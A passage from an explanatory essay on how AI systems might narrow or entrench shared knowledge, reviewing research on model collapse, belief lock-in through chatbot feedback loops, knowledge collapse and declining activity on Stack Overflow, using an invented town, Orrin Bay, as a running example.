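It is much weaker evidence that the text did no harm. Developers changed their methods, data and computing power at the same time, and the curve might have fallen further if people had written every page. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts such a shortfall, but detecting it would require training a second model on the same amount of purely human text. The test material also came from OpenAI's own code, and progress in predicting code needn't extend to local history.

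The curves are even weaker evidence about the tails. A model that had lost much of its variety would score badly, because it would give very low probabilities to much of the text it was tested on. But an average can hide the loss of individual facts. Suppose one token in a million states a fact as rare as the year an obscure footbridge was built, and a new model's probability for the right token drops from 50% to 0.5%. The model has effectively forgotten these facts, yet its average score worsens by only 0.000005, about 1/50,000 of the improvement since GPT-3.5.

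Pretraining loss also measures only the base model. A base model may give the cannery a reasonable probability while the assistant built from it rarely mentions it, because developers have trained and adjusted the assistant to prefer more typical answers. To detect this, developers would have to ask each new assistant the same questions about obscure subjects many times and count how many different true things it said.

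## When a model and its users count each other's beliefs as evidence

A language model could help entrench a false belief if it learned the belief from its users and they took its answers as confirmation, even if it kept getting better at predicting text. This is the core of the lock-in hypothesis. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model of this, users tell a chatbot what they believe, the chatbot combines their beliefs and announces the result, and each user treats the result as independent evidence. But the result already includes her own opinion, so she counts it twice. She then reports her increased confidence to the chatbot, which passes it on to the other users.

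### One clue that keeps coming back

In an invented example that follows these rules, 100 residents of Orrin Bay are trying to work out when the footbridge opened. Each month every resident finds one new clue, such as an old photograph that dates the bridge to within ten years or so. The clues' errors are random and unrelated. Each resident tells the chatbot her best estimate and her confidence in it, measured in clues. The chatbot pools the estimates and announces its own estimate and confidence, which the residents combine with the clues they have found themselves.

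The chatbot counts each resident's confidence at a fifth of what she states, and the residents discount the chatbot's confidence in the same way.

When a resident reports her first clue, the chatbot counts it as 0.2 of a clue. All hundred residents hear the chatbot's announcement and each count that part of it as 0.04 of a clue. When they report back, their contributions total 4 clues, and the chatbot counts a fifth of that, or 0.8. This first echo has four times the weight the chatbot originally gave the clue. Each later echo is four times as large as the one before, so the tenth counts as about 210,000 clues, although nobody has learned anything more from the photograph.

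If the residents and the chatbot gave each other's confidence a weight of 0.05, each echo would have a quarter of the weight of the last (100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25), and the extra weight would soon stop growing.

### The condition for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues put these discounts into a table called the trust matrix, W. Each entry states how much the participant in that row counts the confidence of the participant in that column. Zero means ignoring it, 1 means accepting it in full, and a number above 1 means trusting it more than one's own. With a chatbot and two users, the matrix is:

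| | Chatbot | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

The model measures confidence as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a belief. If p is the list of precisions that participants have earned from their own observations and q the list they state, then at each step

new q = new p + W × old q

The first term grows by a fixed amount each step. The second keeps multiplying by W, and it takes over if W's spectral radius, the factor by which repeated multiplication eventually stretches a list of numbers, is above 1. For N participants, one of them a chatbot, this happens when

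(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and one chatbot, N is 101, so trust above 0.1 in each direction is enough. In Qiu and colleagues' numerical simulations, groups converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, and all 15 groups settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

Early noise then outweighs all later evidence, because the earliest observations have gone around the loop the most times. In Orrin Bay, the first month's clues end up with three quarters of the total weight, and each later month's clues get a quarter of the weight of the month before. After a year, the residents have found 1,200 clues, but the chatbot is as confident as if there were about 149 million. Even a new document worth a thousand ordinary clues would hardly change the shared estimate.

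The theorem can't be right as printed. According to it, participants' private estimates, which average only their own observations, fail to reach the truth, but an average of more and more independent observations always reaches it. The proof in the appendix is instead about the beliefs participants hold after taking in what others state. If the theorem is read that way, each resident could find the right year by averaging the clues in her own notebook, but she believes and repeats the wrong one.

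### How wrong the group would be

In the theorem, a value is false if it isn't exactly right, however small the error. In the Orrin Bay example, if a clue is typically off by ten years, the group settles on a date that is typically off by only about nine months. Stronger feedback could at worst leave the group with the average of the first month's hundred clues, which is typically off by a year. With a million residents, that average would typically be off by a few days, so the residents would be far too certain of a date that was nearly right.

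This reassurance depends on the chatbot having no opinion at the start. Suppose it instead begins by stating 1913 as confidently as if it had seen nine clues. If everyone pooled the evidence without double counting, the residents' own clues would outweigh that claim within months. With the feedback, the claim keeps about half of the total weight, and the town settles on roughly 1922. A hallucination that arrives before the evidence can therefore cause a lasting error that random mistakes among many users would not. Giving early claims this much weight would also stop a group from tracking a quantity that changes, such as the town's population.

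### Whether anyone discounts an echo

The result requires people to ignore the shared origin of what they hear, and there is some evidence that they do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated an AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. But the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which in Qiu and colleagues' terms means a low λ₂ and weaker feedback.

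Two theoretical papers analyze how this mistake affects a single person's accuracy. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the extra error grows in proportion to the overlap between the person's information and the AI's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that a weak AI can do more harm than good when this overlap is large, and that trusting the AI less reduces the harm without correcting the mistake. It recommends training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

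One experiment gives a reason to doubt that confidence would keep growing. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. After an "over" recommendation, people who had already put the probability above about 62% hardly changed their answers on average. People changed their answers most when the recommendation contradicted a near-certain belief.

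Both findings fit badly with lock-in, in which agreement keeps adding confidence and contrary evidence stops changing people's minds. However, the AI in this experiment didn't say how sure it was, and it hadn't learned anything from the participants. A chatbot that replied "definitely 1913, as many residents confirm" might have more effect. Also, only 47% of participants clearly ignored agreement when analyzed individually.

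The chatbot could do the discounting instead. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models sets of reports, each labeled as a new observation or as a repeat of an earlier one. With ordinary training on the task, eight repeats still shifted a model's odds by a factor of about 2.7 on average, enough to raise its confidence from 50% to 73%. Training that penalized any change after a repeat cut the shift to a factor of about 1.1, and the models still responded to new observations. But this result depended heavily on the labels. Huang and colleagues treat identifying a report's source as a separate problem, and the woman's history page has no label saying that a chatbot supplied the date.

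### Friends and crowds

The users in Qiu and colleagues' model talk only to the chatbot. Letting them talk to each other would make lock-in easier under the same rules, because each added connection is another way for people's own beliefs to come back to them as apparent evidence. If each resident had eleven friends and gave each friend's confidence a weight of one tenth, the spectral radius would be 1.1, and the town would lock in even without the chatbot. People have long lived in networks like this and have still corrected many shared errors. Either they discount repeated opinions better than the model assumes, or new evidence reaches them in ways the model leaves out. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on people could prevent lock-in.

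The size of the group matters even more. If trust stays fixed as the group grows, lock-in with a million users would require the chatbot and each user to count the other's confidence at barely more than a thousandth of their own. But doubling the number of users doesn't necessarily double their combined influence. If the chatbot averages its users, so that its total trust in them is always 1, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the chatbot's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. Nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real chatbot, so we can't use the formula to determine which side of the threshold we are on.

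### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model from OpenAI, play 100 people with opinions on four questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, every simulated person consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had access to the group's opinions. Each person then revised their opinion according to an assigned level of trust. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

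Opinions converged on all four questions, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. The average opinion on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

The instructions may explain part of this. They described the authority as an expert and told the simulated people to state an unambiguous view in fewer than ten words, without calling the issue complex. These demands could push opinions toward the extremes even without feedback. The questions also had no agreed answer and the simulation introduced no new evidence, so it can't show a group keeping a false belief despite the facts.

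Language models also may not revise opinions as people do. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three messages about a topic such as universal basic income and rated their views before and after. Models that role-played these people, based on their traits and starting views, struggled to reproduce the changes.

### What people typed to ChatGPT

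Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that mirrored ChatGPT. The collection contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. If new versions of a model learn from users and feed their beliefs back to them, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when a new version arrives.

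To measure variety, the researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of branches and broad groups near the trunk. They then measured the typical size of the smallest branch containing two concepts picked at random from users' messages. "Footbridge" and "pier" might share a small branch, while the smallest branch containing "footbridge" and "inflation" might be the whole tree. The score ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, a typical shared branch of a thousand would give 0.5. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

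Over the year, variety on this measure fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The test of version changes checked whether the trend bent suddenly on the day the site switched versions, since most other influences change gradually. The trend bent downward at all three switches. Other measures mostly agreed for the earliest GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switches with data. For the second GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six measures showed a significant downward bend, and one bent upward.

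The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users, to check whether the bends came from a change in who was using the site. Variety was lower after version changes on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, with 181 users, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. GPT-4 data are missing for four months, and something else could have changed on the same days. They are less cautious in their summary for general readers, where they report "noticeable and sustained drops" after new versions and leave out the mixed results.

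Even a clear bend would not show that the loop exists. A new version may write differently, refuse different requests or suit different tasks, and any of these could change what people type even if the model had not learned their beliefs. The study also measured which subjects people raised, not what they believed about them, and someone who asks about abortion every day may still have changed her mind about it.

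### Whose beliefs the model counts

The users in Qiu and colleagues' main example all have the same influence. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study groups in which some people's beliefs count for more. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and none afterward. From then on she keeps averaging the beliefs of the people she listens to with the output of an AI:

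new belief = (1 − β) × average of her contacts' beliefs + β × AI's output

Here β is how much she relies on the AI. The AI's output is an average too:

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's current beliefs

The training weights in the last average determine how much each group counts. The AI updates quickly when ρ is low and slowly when ρ is close to 1. Everybody eventually agrees, and the learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of the original evidence.

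Suppose 200 people live by the harbor in Orrin Bay and 100 live on the hill, and residents are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own neighborhood as to someone in the other. The harbor's evidence should make up 66.7% of the consensus. Conversation alone gives it 75.9%, because harbor people mostly hear each other and their views also reach the hill. The table shows the harbor's share, calculated with Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, after adding an AI whose training weights each neighborhood by its population.

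| Reliance on the AI, harbor / hill | Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| 80% / 5% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| 5% / 80% | 79.4% | 72.4% |

The slow AI brings the consensus closer to 66.7% in every row. When only the hill relies on the fast AI, the consensus ends up farther from 66.7% than with conversation alone, because the AI keeps repeating to the hill what the harbor is currently saying.

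Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, virtually no choice of training weights improves on conversation alone in every situation they consider. If it updates more slowly, some choices do. They explain that a fast AI closely tracks beliefs that people and the AI itself have already distorted.

The model's rules suggest that a slow AI also helps because it preserves its first output, which averages people's original evidence before anyone has influenced anyone else. That average is somewhat like the archive of human text that keeps a retrained model from drifting. A slow AI would presumably help less if its first training text already contained an earlier model's opinions. Retrieval is closer to the fast case because it needs no retraining.

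The theorem's test is demanding because one choice of weights has to help at every combination of reliance and across a wide range of segregation. For this town, that range includes people being more than forty times as likely to be connected to someone in their own neighborhood as to someone outside it. In an appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the designers know the town, they can always find weights that help, even with a fast AI. So the result is a warning about designing for unknown conditions, and doesn't mean that fast AI usually makes groups less accurate.

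### Several local models or one global one

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with several local ones. In this version, harbor people have evidence about one topic, such as the tides, and hill people about another, such as the upper road's condition. Each local AI learns only from the neighborhood that knows its topic, and that neighborhood relies on the AI more than the other neighborhood does. Using local AIs improves on conversation alone for both topics.

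A global AI that uses the same training weights for every topic does worse than the local ones on at least one topic. If the harbor's beliefs get 70% of the final weight on every topic, people lose 30% of the relevant evidence about the tides and 70% of it about the road. The two losses always add up to 100%, so reducing one increases the other. With local AIs, the two losses add up to less than 100%.

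Much of this happens because the global AI isn't allowed to use different weights for different topics. A large language model could in principle learn to give harbor people more weight on tides and hill people more on roads. The formal model also starts people who know nothing about a topic with a belief of zero rather than no view, which pulls the average down. The safer conclusion is that an AI should weight people by what they know about the subject, whether the developer uses one model or many. For the footbridge, that would mean giving the town archive more weight than a hundred pages that repeat one another.

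### Where the two theories differ

In both theories, people take in beliefs without checking whether they have heard them before, but the resulting danger differs. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, users keep receiving evidence but stop responding to it because stated confidence grows without limit. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, users state no confidence and receive no later evidence. Their consensus is always a weighted average of what people originally knew, so it stays within the range of the original evidence and can go wrong only by giving the wrong people too much weight.

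In Qiu and colleagues' model, a smaller λ₁ or λ₂ would prevent runaway confidence, so the remedy is less trust. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people who rely on a slow AI with well-chosen weights end up closer to the truth than people who ignore it. A user can't tell from a chatbot's answer which of these situations she is in.

### What people have done in experiments

The 2026 experiments with human subjects test parts of the loop. Agarwal et al. and Kovach et al. studied how people combine an AI's output with their own beliefs, but the AI didn't learn from the participants. Glickman and Sharot came closer by training a network on people's judgments, but to complete the loop they would have needed to train a second network on the judgments of the people the first one had influenced.

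Some researchers have put people and AI systems into the same network. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants revised stories that others had written. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions end up less polarized in mixed networks. These results suggest that the simulation with 100 copies of one model may exaggerate how quickly a human population would converge.

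Acemoglu and colleagues call for experiments that vary an AI's training weights. Qiu and colleagues propose randomized trials, run either by AI companies or through a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test lock-in itself, researchers would have to let a chatbot learn from one group over many rounds and give a comparison group a chatbot that learned nothing from them. They would then have to show both groups strong new evidence that their shared answer was wrong.

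## When easy answers reduce the search for knowledge

A community can lose knowledge even if nobody believes anything false. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells everyone who asks that the footbridge at Orrin Bay opened in 1931. People no longer have to visit the town archive for the date, so they don't come across the cannery's wage books on the next shelf. Researchers call it knowledge collapse when a community knows or seeks out less because AI answers take less effort than learning. Unlike lock-in, knowledge collapse doesn't require anyone to count the same evidence twice, and more accurate answers don't necessarily prevent it.

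### Cheap answers from the middle of the range

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulated a community of 25 people. Each person can pay full price to sample from everything there is to know, as a historian does in an archive, pay less for an AI answer that comes only from the middle of that range, or do neither. The community's picture of the world is built from its 100 most recent samples. People earn a reward for moving that picture closer to the truth, much as an inventor profits from a patent, and they choose between the two sources based on the recent returns from each.

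In the default version, the AI's answers lie within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, and a new generation arrives every ten rounds. Newcomers assume the community's current beliefs cover the full range of knowledge, so they don't look for what has already been lost. Peterson measured the distance between these beliefs and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount on AI answers and about 2.3 times as large, 0.22, with a 20% discount. With a 50% discount it was 0.40, which is more than four times the distance with no discount, although the paper's text gives 3.2 times.

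The AI's answers in this simulation are all true, but they do damage by leaving out rare knowledge. People can repair much of that damage by searching for rare knowledge themselves. As the community's beliefs narrow, a sample from the neglected tails moves them further toward the truth, which makes the search more rewarding. Beliefs stayed closer to the truth when people learned quickly which source was more rewarding, and when the AI's discount was small. The AI did hardly any harm when it covered two standard deviations instead of 0.75. Without new generations, the community lost some of the tails, but the loss didn't keep growing.

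The default AI in Peterson's paper, published in the journal *AI and Society* in January 2025, is very narrow. Its cutoff of 0.75 standard deviations excludes more than two fifths of everything there is to know, while a cutoff of two would exclude well under a tenth. The 0.75 is an assumption and doesn't come from measurements of a chatbot, but Peterson does give an example of real models leaving out something common. When he had two small models from 2023 list languages, they named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, though about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian.

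In another respect the simulation may be too hopeful, because someone who found the wage books in Orrin Bay would be unlikely to earn anything from them.

### Knowledge as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who get no reward for adding to shared knowledge and do so only as a by-product of working for their own benefit. The model separates general knowledge, which everyone can use, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient, and working out a hard case teaches her about both.

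In an invented example, a skipper crossing the sandbar at Orrin Bay has to know where the sandbanks lie and how her own boat will handle with today's load. If she is wrong about either, she runs aground. Practice runs teach her about both, and the harbor's other skippers hear what she learns about the sandbanks. But one skipper's runs add almost nothing to the skippers' shared knowledge, so she makes them only to learn how her own boat handles. The sandbanks also shift, so old knowledge of them becomes less useful every year.

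Let X be the precision of the harbor's knowledge of the sandbanks, and Y the precision of a skipper's knowledge of her boat. Leaving out some constants,

Y = what she knew already + her own effort + the AI's precision

next year's X = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (X + everyone's effort) + drift)

An AI that tells each skipper how her boat will handle directly increases her knowledge of the boat (Y). It also gives her less reason to practice, so knowledge of the sandbanks (X) falls. The less she knows about the sandbanks, the less it helps to know her boat, so she practices even less.

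The table shows the long-run result with illustrative numbers. Each skipper's knowledge of her boat starts with a precision of 1. An effort of e adds e to that precision. The burden of that effort is e²/2, on a scale where a successful crossing is worth 1. Together, the skippers add 50e to X, and the drift is 0.25. "Right" means off by less than one unit.

| AI's precision about each boat | Right about the sandbanks | Right about her own boat | Right about both |
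|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 92% | 72% | 66% |
| 2 | 85% | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 66% | 99% | 65% |
| 8 | 44% | 99.7% | 44% |

The most accurate AI would look excellent at first. In the year it arrived, the skippers would still have their old knowledge of the sandbanks, and they would be right about both 92% of the time. A trial that ended that year would miss the later decline to 44%.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that, under a mild condition, there is one best level of AI accuracy, and any improvement beyond it leaves people worse off in the long run. Complete collapse, in which general knowledge disappears, can happen only if people's effort is very sensitive to its reward. The elasticity must be above 4, which means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts learning by more than a third. In such a community, if general knowledge falls below a certain level, the reward for learning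 becomes too small to sustain it, and it gradually disappears. More accurate AI raises that level, and beyond a certain accuracy general knowledge disappears no matter how much the community had at the start.

Because the skippers' elasticity is only 1, they aren't trapped and would recover if someone switched off the AI. But they are still much worse off with the most accurate version than with no AI.

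### Making the AI less accurate on purpose

The three researchers propose that a regulator add noise to AI recommendations to cap their accuracy at the best level. If general knowledge has fallen too low to recover under that cap, the regulator would first impose a temporary moratorium on the recommendations. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT center that published the paper, calls this two-phase policy generally necessary, but the paper says the moratorium is unnecessary if enough general knowledge remains.

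The moratorium seems to sacrifice little welfare partly because the paper averages welfare over an endless future, so a moratorium of any finite length doesn't lower the average. A regulator would also have to set the accuracy cap close to the level that destroys all general knowledge. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the best accuracy works out at more than 80% of that level, and nobody has measured either.

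Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that a country leading in AI would have little interest in an international limit. They prefer the paper's other remedy, better pooling of what people learn, for instance through public forums and open repositories. Better pooling always helps in the model, but using an AI to do it is riskier, since in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' analysis a single global AI did worse than several local ones on at least one topic.

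### Retired pilots and other missing people

Everyone in the model is a learner with the same motives who acts once and is then replaced by an identical learner. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people who keep and teach knowledge. Anthropologists have long thought that grandmothers matter to human evolution because they provide for the young and pass on what they know. Experienced teachers and senior doctors may play a similar role at work. These people don't study to make their own next decision, so an AI that makes that decision easier gives them no reason to stop studying.

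This objection is strong, because in the Orrin Bay example a small group of committed people is enough to reverse the conclusion that a very accurate AI is worse than none. Suppose some retired pilots keep surveying the sandbanks whatever the skippers do, and add about a ninth as much knowledge as the skippers together added before the AI came. With the pilots and an AI at a precision of 8, the skippers are right about both 79% of the time, compared with 44% with the same AI and no pilots, and 67% with the pilots and no AI.

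Robbins notes that the paper already contains the same mathematics in an extension where AI itself produces some general knowledge. A steady supply of general knowledge from any source keeps it from falling to zero, but it still shrinks as the AI's advice improves. The pilots may not provide a steady supply. If apprentices ask a chatbot instead, the pilots lose their pupils, and a generation later there may be no retired pilots who know the sandbanks.

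The basic model also assumes that AI creates no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi think this is its weakest assumption, and point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The extension only partly addresses their objection, because it holds the AI's discoveries constant while the AI's advice improves, though the same progress could improve the discoveries too. If an AI surveyed the sandbanks as thoroughly as the skippers once did, the skippers would still be right about both roughly 92% of the time.

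People may also notice that something has gone wrong. A skipper who runs aground, for example, has a good reason to start practicing again. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model in which copying from an AI stops being self-defeating once people relearn for themselves after a copied answer fails. This works best when failures are quick and obvious. It would do little for knowledge of the cannery, because not knowing about it causes no visible failure.

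Kallel and El Louadi call the elasticity of effort the model's key unknown, and propose measuring it as companies introduce AI to different teams at different times. But they define it as how strongly effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the model's threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward. Their experiment would be worth doing, but it wouldn't by itself show whether a community is above or below that threshold. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share the solutions, a possibility the model leaves out.

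### A tipping point missing from the equations

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, try to join this decline in human learning to model collapse. Their model follows human ability (H), the quality of shared data (Q) and the capability of AI models (M), given people's reliance on AI (u, from 0 to 1):

change in H = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

change in Q = cH − dαuM + r₂

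change in M = eQ − fβαuM + r₃

The r terms stand for outside help such as education, and the other letters are positive constants. According to the paper, the system improves while reliance is low, then declines once u passes a critical value.

These equations don't produce the tipping the paper claims. That kind of tipping, a transcritical bifurcation, requires two resting points that meet and exchange stability. The equations are linear and have exactly one resting point at any reliance above zero. That point is always stable, because H returns to its resting value at rate bu, and the behavior of Q and M depends on the solutions of λ² + fβαuλ + edαu = 0, which have negative real parts when the constants are positive.

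The critical value in the paper's simulation is just the point where a smooth curve bends most sharply. In its equations, all three quantities decline gradually as reliance rises, largely because the simulation starts from the assumption that reliance wears down human ability.

### Whether people have stopped asking each other

The best-known evidence that people share less comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to an earlier study cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that by the end of November 2025, three years after the release, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below their earlier trend.

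The number of easy questions fell fastest. Among questions about the programming language Python, the share that Han and colleagues' software classed as basic fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT to about 7%, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%. If the total number of Python questions also fell by 80%, the number of advanced ones fell by about 28%, even though their share rose.

Common topics also lost share to rare ones, which fits Peterson's idea that people will go elsewhere for what an AI doesn't cover well. This shift also suggests that the site had already answered many of the lost questions, so the public lost less than the 80% figure implies.

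AI does not explain all of the decline on every site. On a sister site for developers on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But cryptocurrency markets slumped in 2022 and 2023, and an earlier slump had cut the number of questions by 64%. The most experienced users' share of accepted answers had also dropped from 53.5% to 10.9% between 2020 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released.

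People don't seem to have stopped asking for advice on Reddit since ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities for practical advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after the release, posts to the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the statistical range excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%. By 2024 and 2025 the relative rise was 24%, although Google had begun to show Reddit's content differently by then. Text detectors suggested that the share of AI-written posts had grown by only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities, which is too little to hide a large departure of human users.

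Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that different kinds of community had already been drifting apart. Posts to communities such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions out of curiosity, fell by 18% after the release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year. This drift could explain some of the smaller declines in other studies. It can hardly explain Stack Overflow's larger decline, because falling 18% a year adds up to only about 45% over three years, and Han and colleagues had already allowed for the site's earlier trend.

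The evidence on Wikipedia concerns readers more than writers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported that human page views were down by about 8% on the year before, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation attributes this to generative AI and AI search summaries. It fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. However, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) points out that search summaries can also bring readers to Wikipedia, because they often cite it. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which Google's summaries raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12%.

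None of these counts measures how much people know. A programmer who works through a bug with a chatbot may think as hard as she would have on Stack Overflow, but the next person with the same bug won't find the conversation. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the reasoning may have moved to places researchers can't see. The programmer may lose nothing by this, but a community that depends on public answers is affected much as if she had never solved the problem, unless she or the AI company makes the solution available.

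### What people learn from a summary

Someone who reads an AI summary instead of several web pages might learn less, or might learn the same things faster. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites earlier research in which people recalled more from summaries than from full texts, and better applied what they had learned to related subjects. Frommholz (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, had 30 people use a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. They clicked on slightly fewer results and rephrased their searches slightly less often with the summaries. They also tended to find the work easier and feel more confident in their decisions, but these differences could have been due to chance.

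Writing with AI may do more harm than reading its summaries. Kallel and El Louadi describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which most people who had written essays with a language model couldn't quote from them afterwards. When they later had to write without the model, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the study was small and short and used only one kind of task.

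*Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) compared two aids for people who researched a subject and came back to it later, one based on AI guidance and the other on the users' own writing. People with AI guidance mentioned more concepts in their final summaries (breadth), and those who did their own writing drew more connections between concepts (depth). The AI therefore broadened what each person covered, which is the opposite of what Peterson's model assumes. But the study measured breadth within each summary, and many people's summaries can all be broad while mentioning the same concepts.

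## Whether people's thinking narrows as a retrained model's output does

When many people's summaries mention the same concepts, the group may be losing variety much as a language model does when it trains on its own output. The comparison holds in one respect, because a model trained on its own samples and a user whose chatbot gives her examples that fit her own hypothesis both drift toward an extreme without learning anything.

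In both cases the starting point determines the odds, whatever the truth is. The cannery had a 1% share of the original text, so it had a 1% chance of taking over completely. In Batista and Griffiths' model, a user who starts out 60% sure of a rule and keeps talking to a chatbot that echoes her has a 60% chance of ending up certain of it.

### What a chain of learners passes on

Researchers studied this structure before chatbots existed as iterated learning, in which each person learns from someone who learned the same way. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain leads if everyone applies Bayes' rule. Each learner sees some data, picks a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates new data for the next learner. If learners pick each hypothesis as often as they find it probable after seeing the data, the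 chance that a learner far down the chain holds a given hypothesis equals its probability under the prior that all the learners share, regardless of what the first learner saw.

In an invented example, a resident of Orrin Bay has read the plaque and believes the footbridge opened in 1931. She tells a newcomer, who tells another newcomer, and so on. Each speaker has a 90% chance of stating the year she believes and a 10% chance of swapping its last two digits. The newcomers know that most of the seafront is older than the First World War, so before they hear anything, they think 1913 is 70% likely and 1931 is 30% likely.

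The first newcomer believes 1931 with a probability of 72%, the fifth with 35% and the tenth with 30%. If the resident had believed 1913, the figure for the tenth newcomer would still be 30%. By then the chain carries no information from the plaque, only the newcomers' assumption about the seafront. The same algebraic cancellation keeps average belief at the prior in Batista and Griffiths' model.

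This chain never settles on one year, because every newcomer starts afresh. Other chains reach a state they never leave, which Griffiths and Kalish call a sink. Suppose the newcomers gave 1913 a prior of 95% and always adopted the more likely year. A newcomer who heard "1931" would conclude that the speaker had probably swapped the digits, so she would adopt 1913, and so would everyone after her. A model that copies the frequencies in its training text reaches a sink when one item makes up all of the text. A user who carries her growing certainty from one flattering example to the next is also moving toward a sink.

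Griffiths and Kalish conclude that what people pass on in this way will eventually reflect the learners' minds. If chatbots join many such chains, the result should also reflect the models' leanings, which could be much the same everywhere.

### What people have that a retrained model lacks

In the replacement experiments, each model learns only from what the previous model wrote, but people can also look at the world. Reading the plaque corresponds to adding fresh human data. If one newcomer in five read it, the share who believed the 1931 date would settle at 57% instead of 30%, even though the other four still relied on hearsay and a misleading assumption.

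Remembering older sources is like accumulating training data. A woman who knows her grandfather's account of the bridge, or owns an old guidebook, needn't discard it when a chatbot gives a different date. The older material still becomes a smaller share of the total over time, as it does in training data. Unlike archived text, her memory may also fade.

Checking a claim corresponds to filtering, though Shaw and Nave's participants filtered out very little.

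An argument with a neighbor can supply fresh data if the neighbor knows something new, and can act as a filter if the neighbor spots a mistake. It does neither if the neighbor's opinion came from the same chatbot. People also filter by choosing what to read, a choice developers normally make for a model. A person may get bored with similar answers and visit the archive, or may read only what agrees with her.

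The mathematics of collapse therefore can't tell us how much people narrow, because it leaves out most of what they do.

### Better stories that resemble one another

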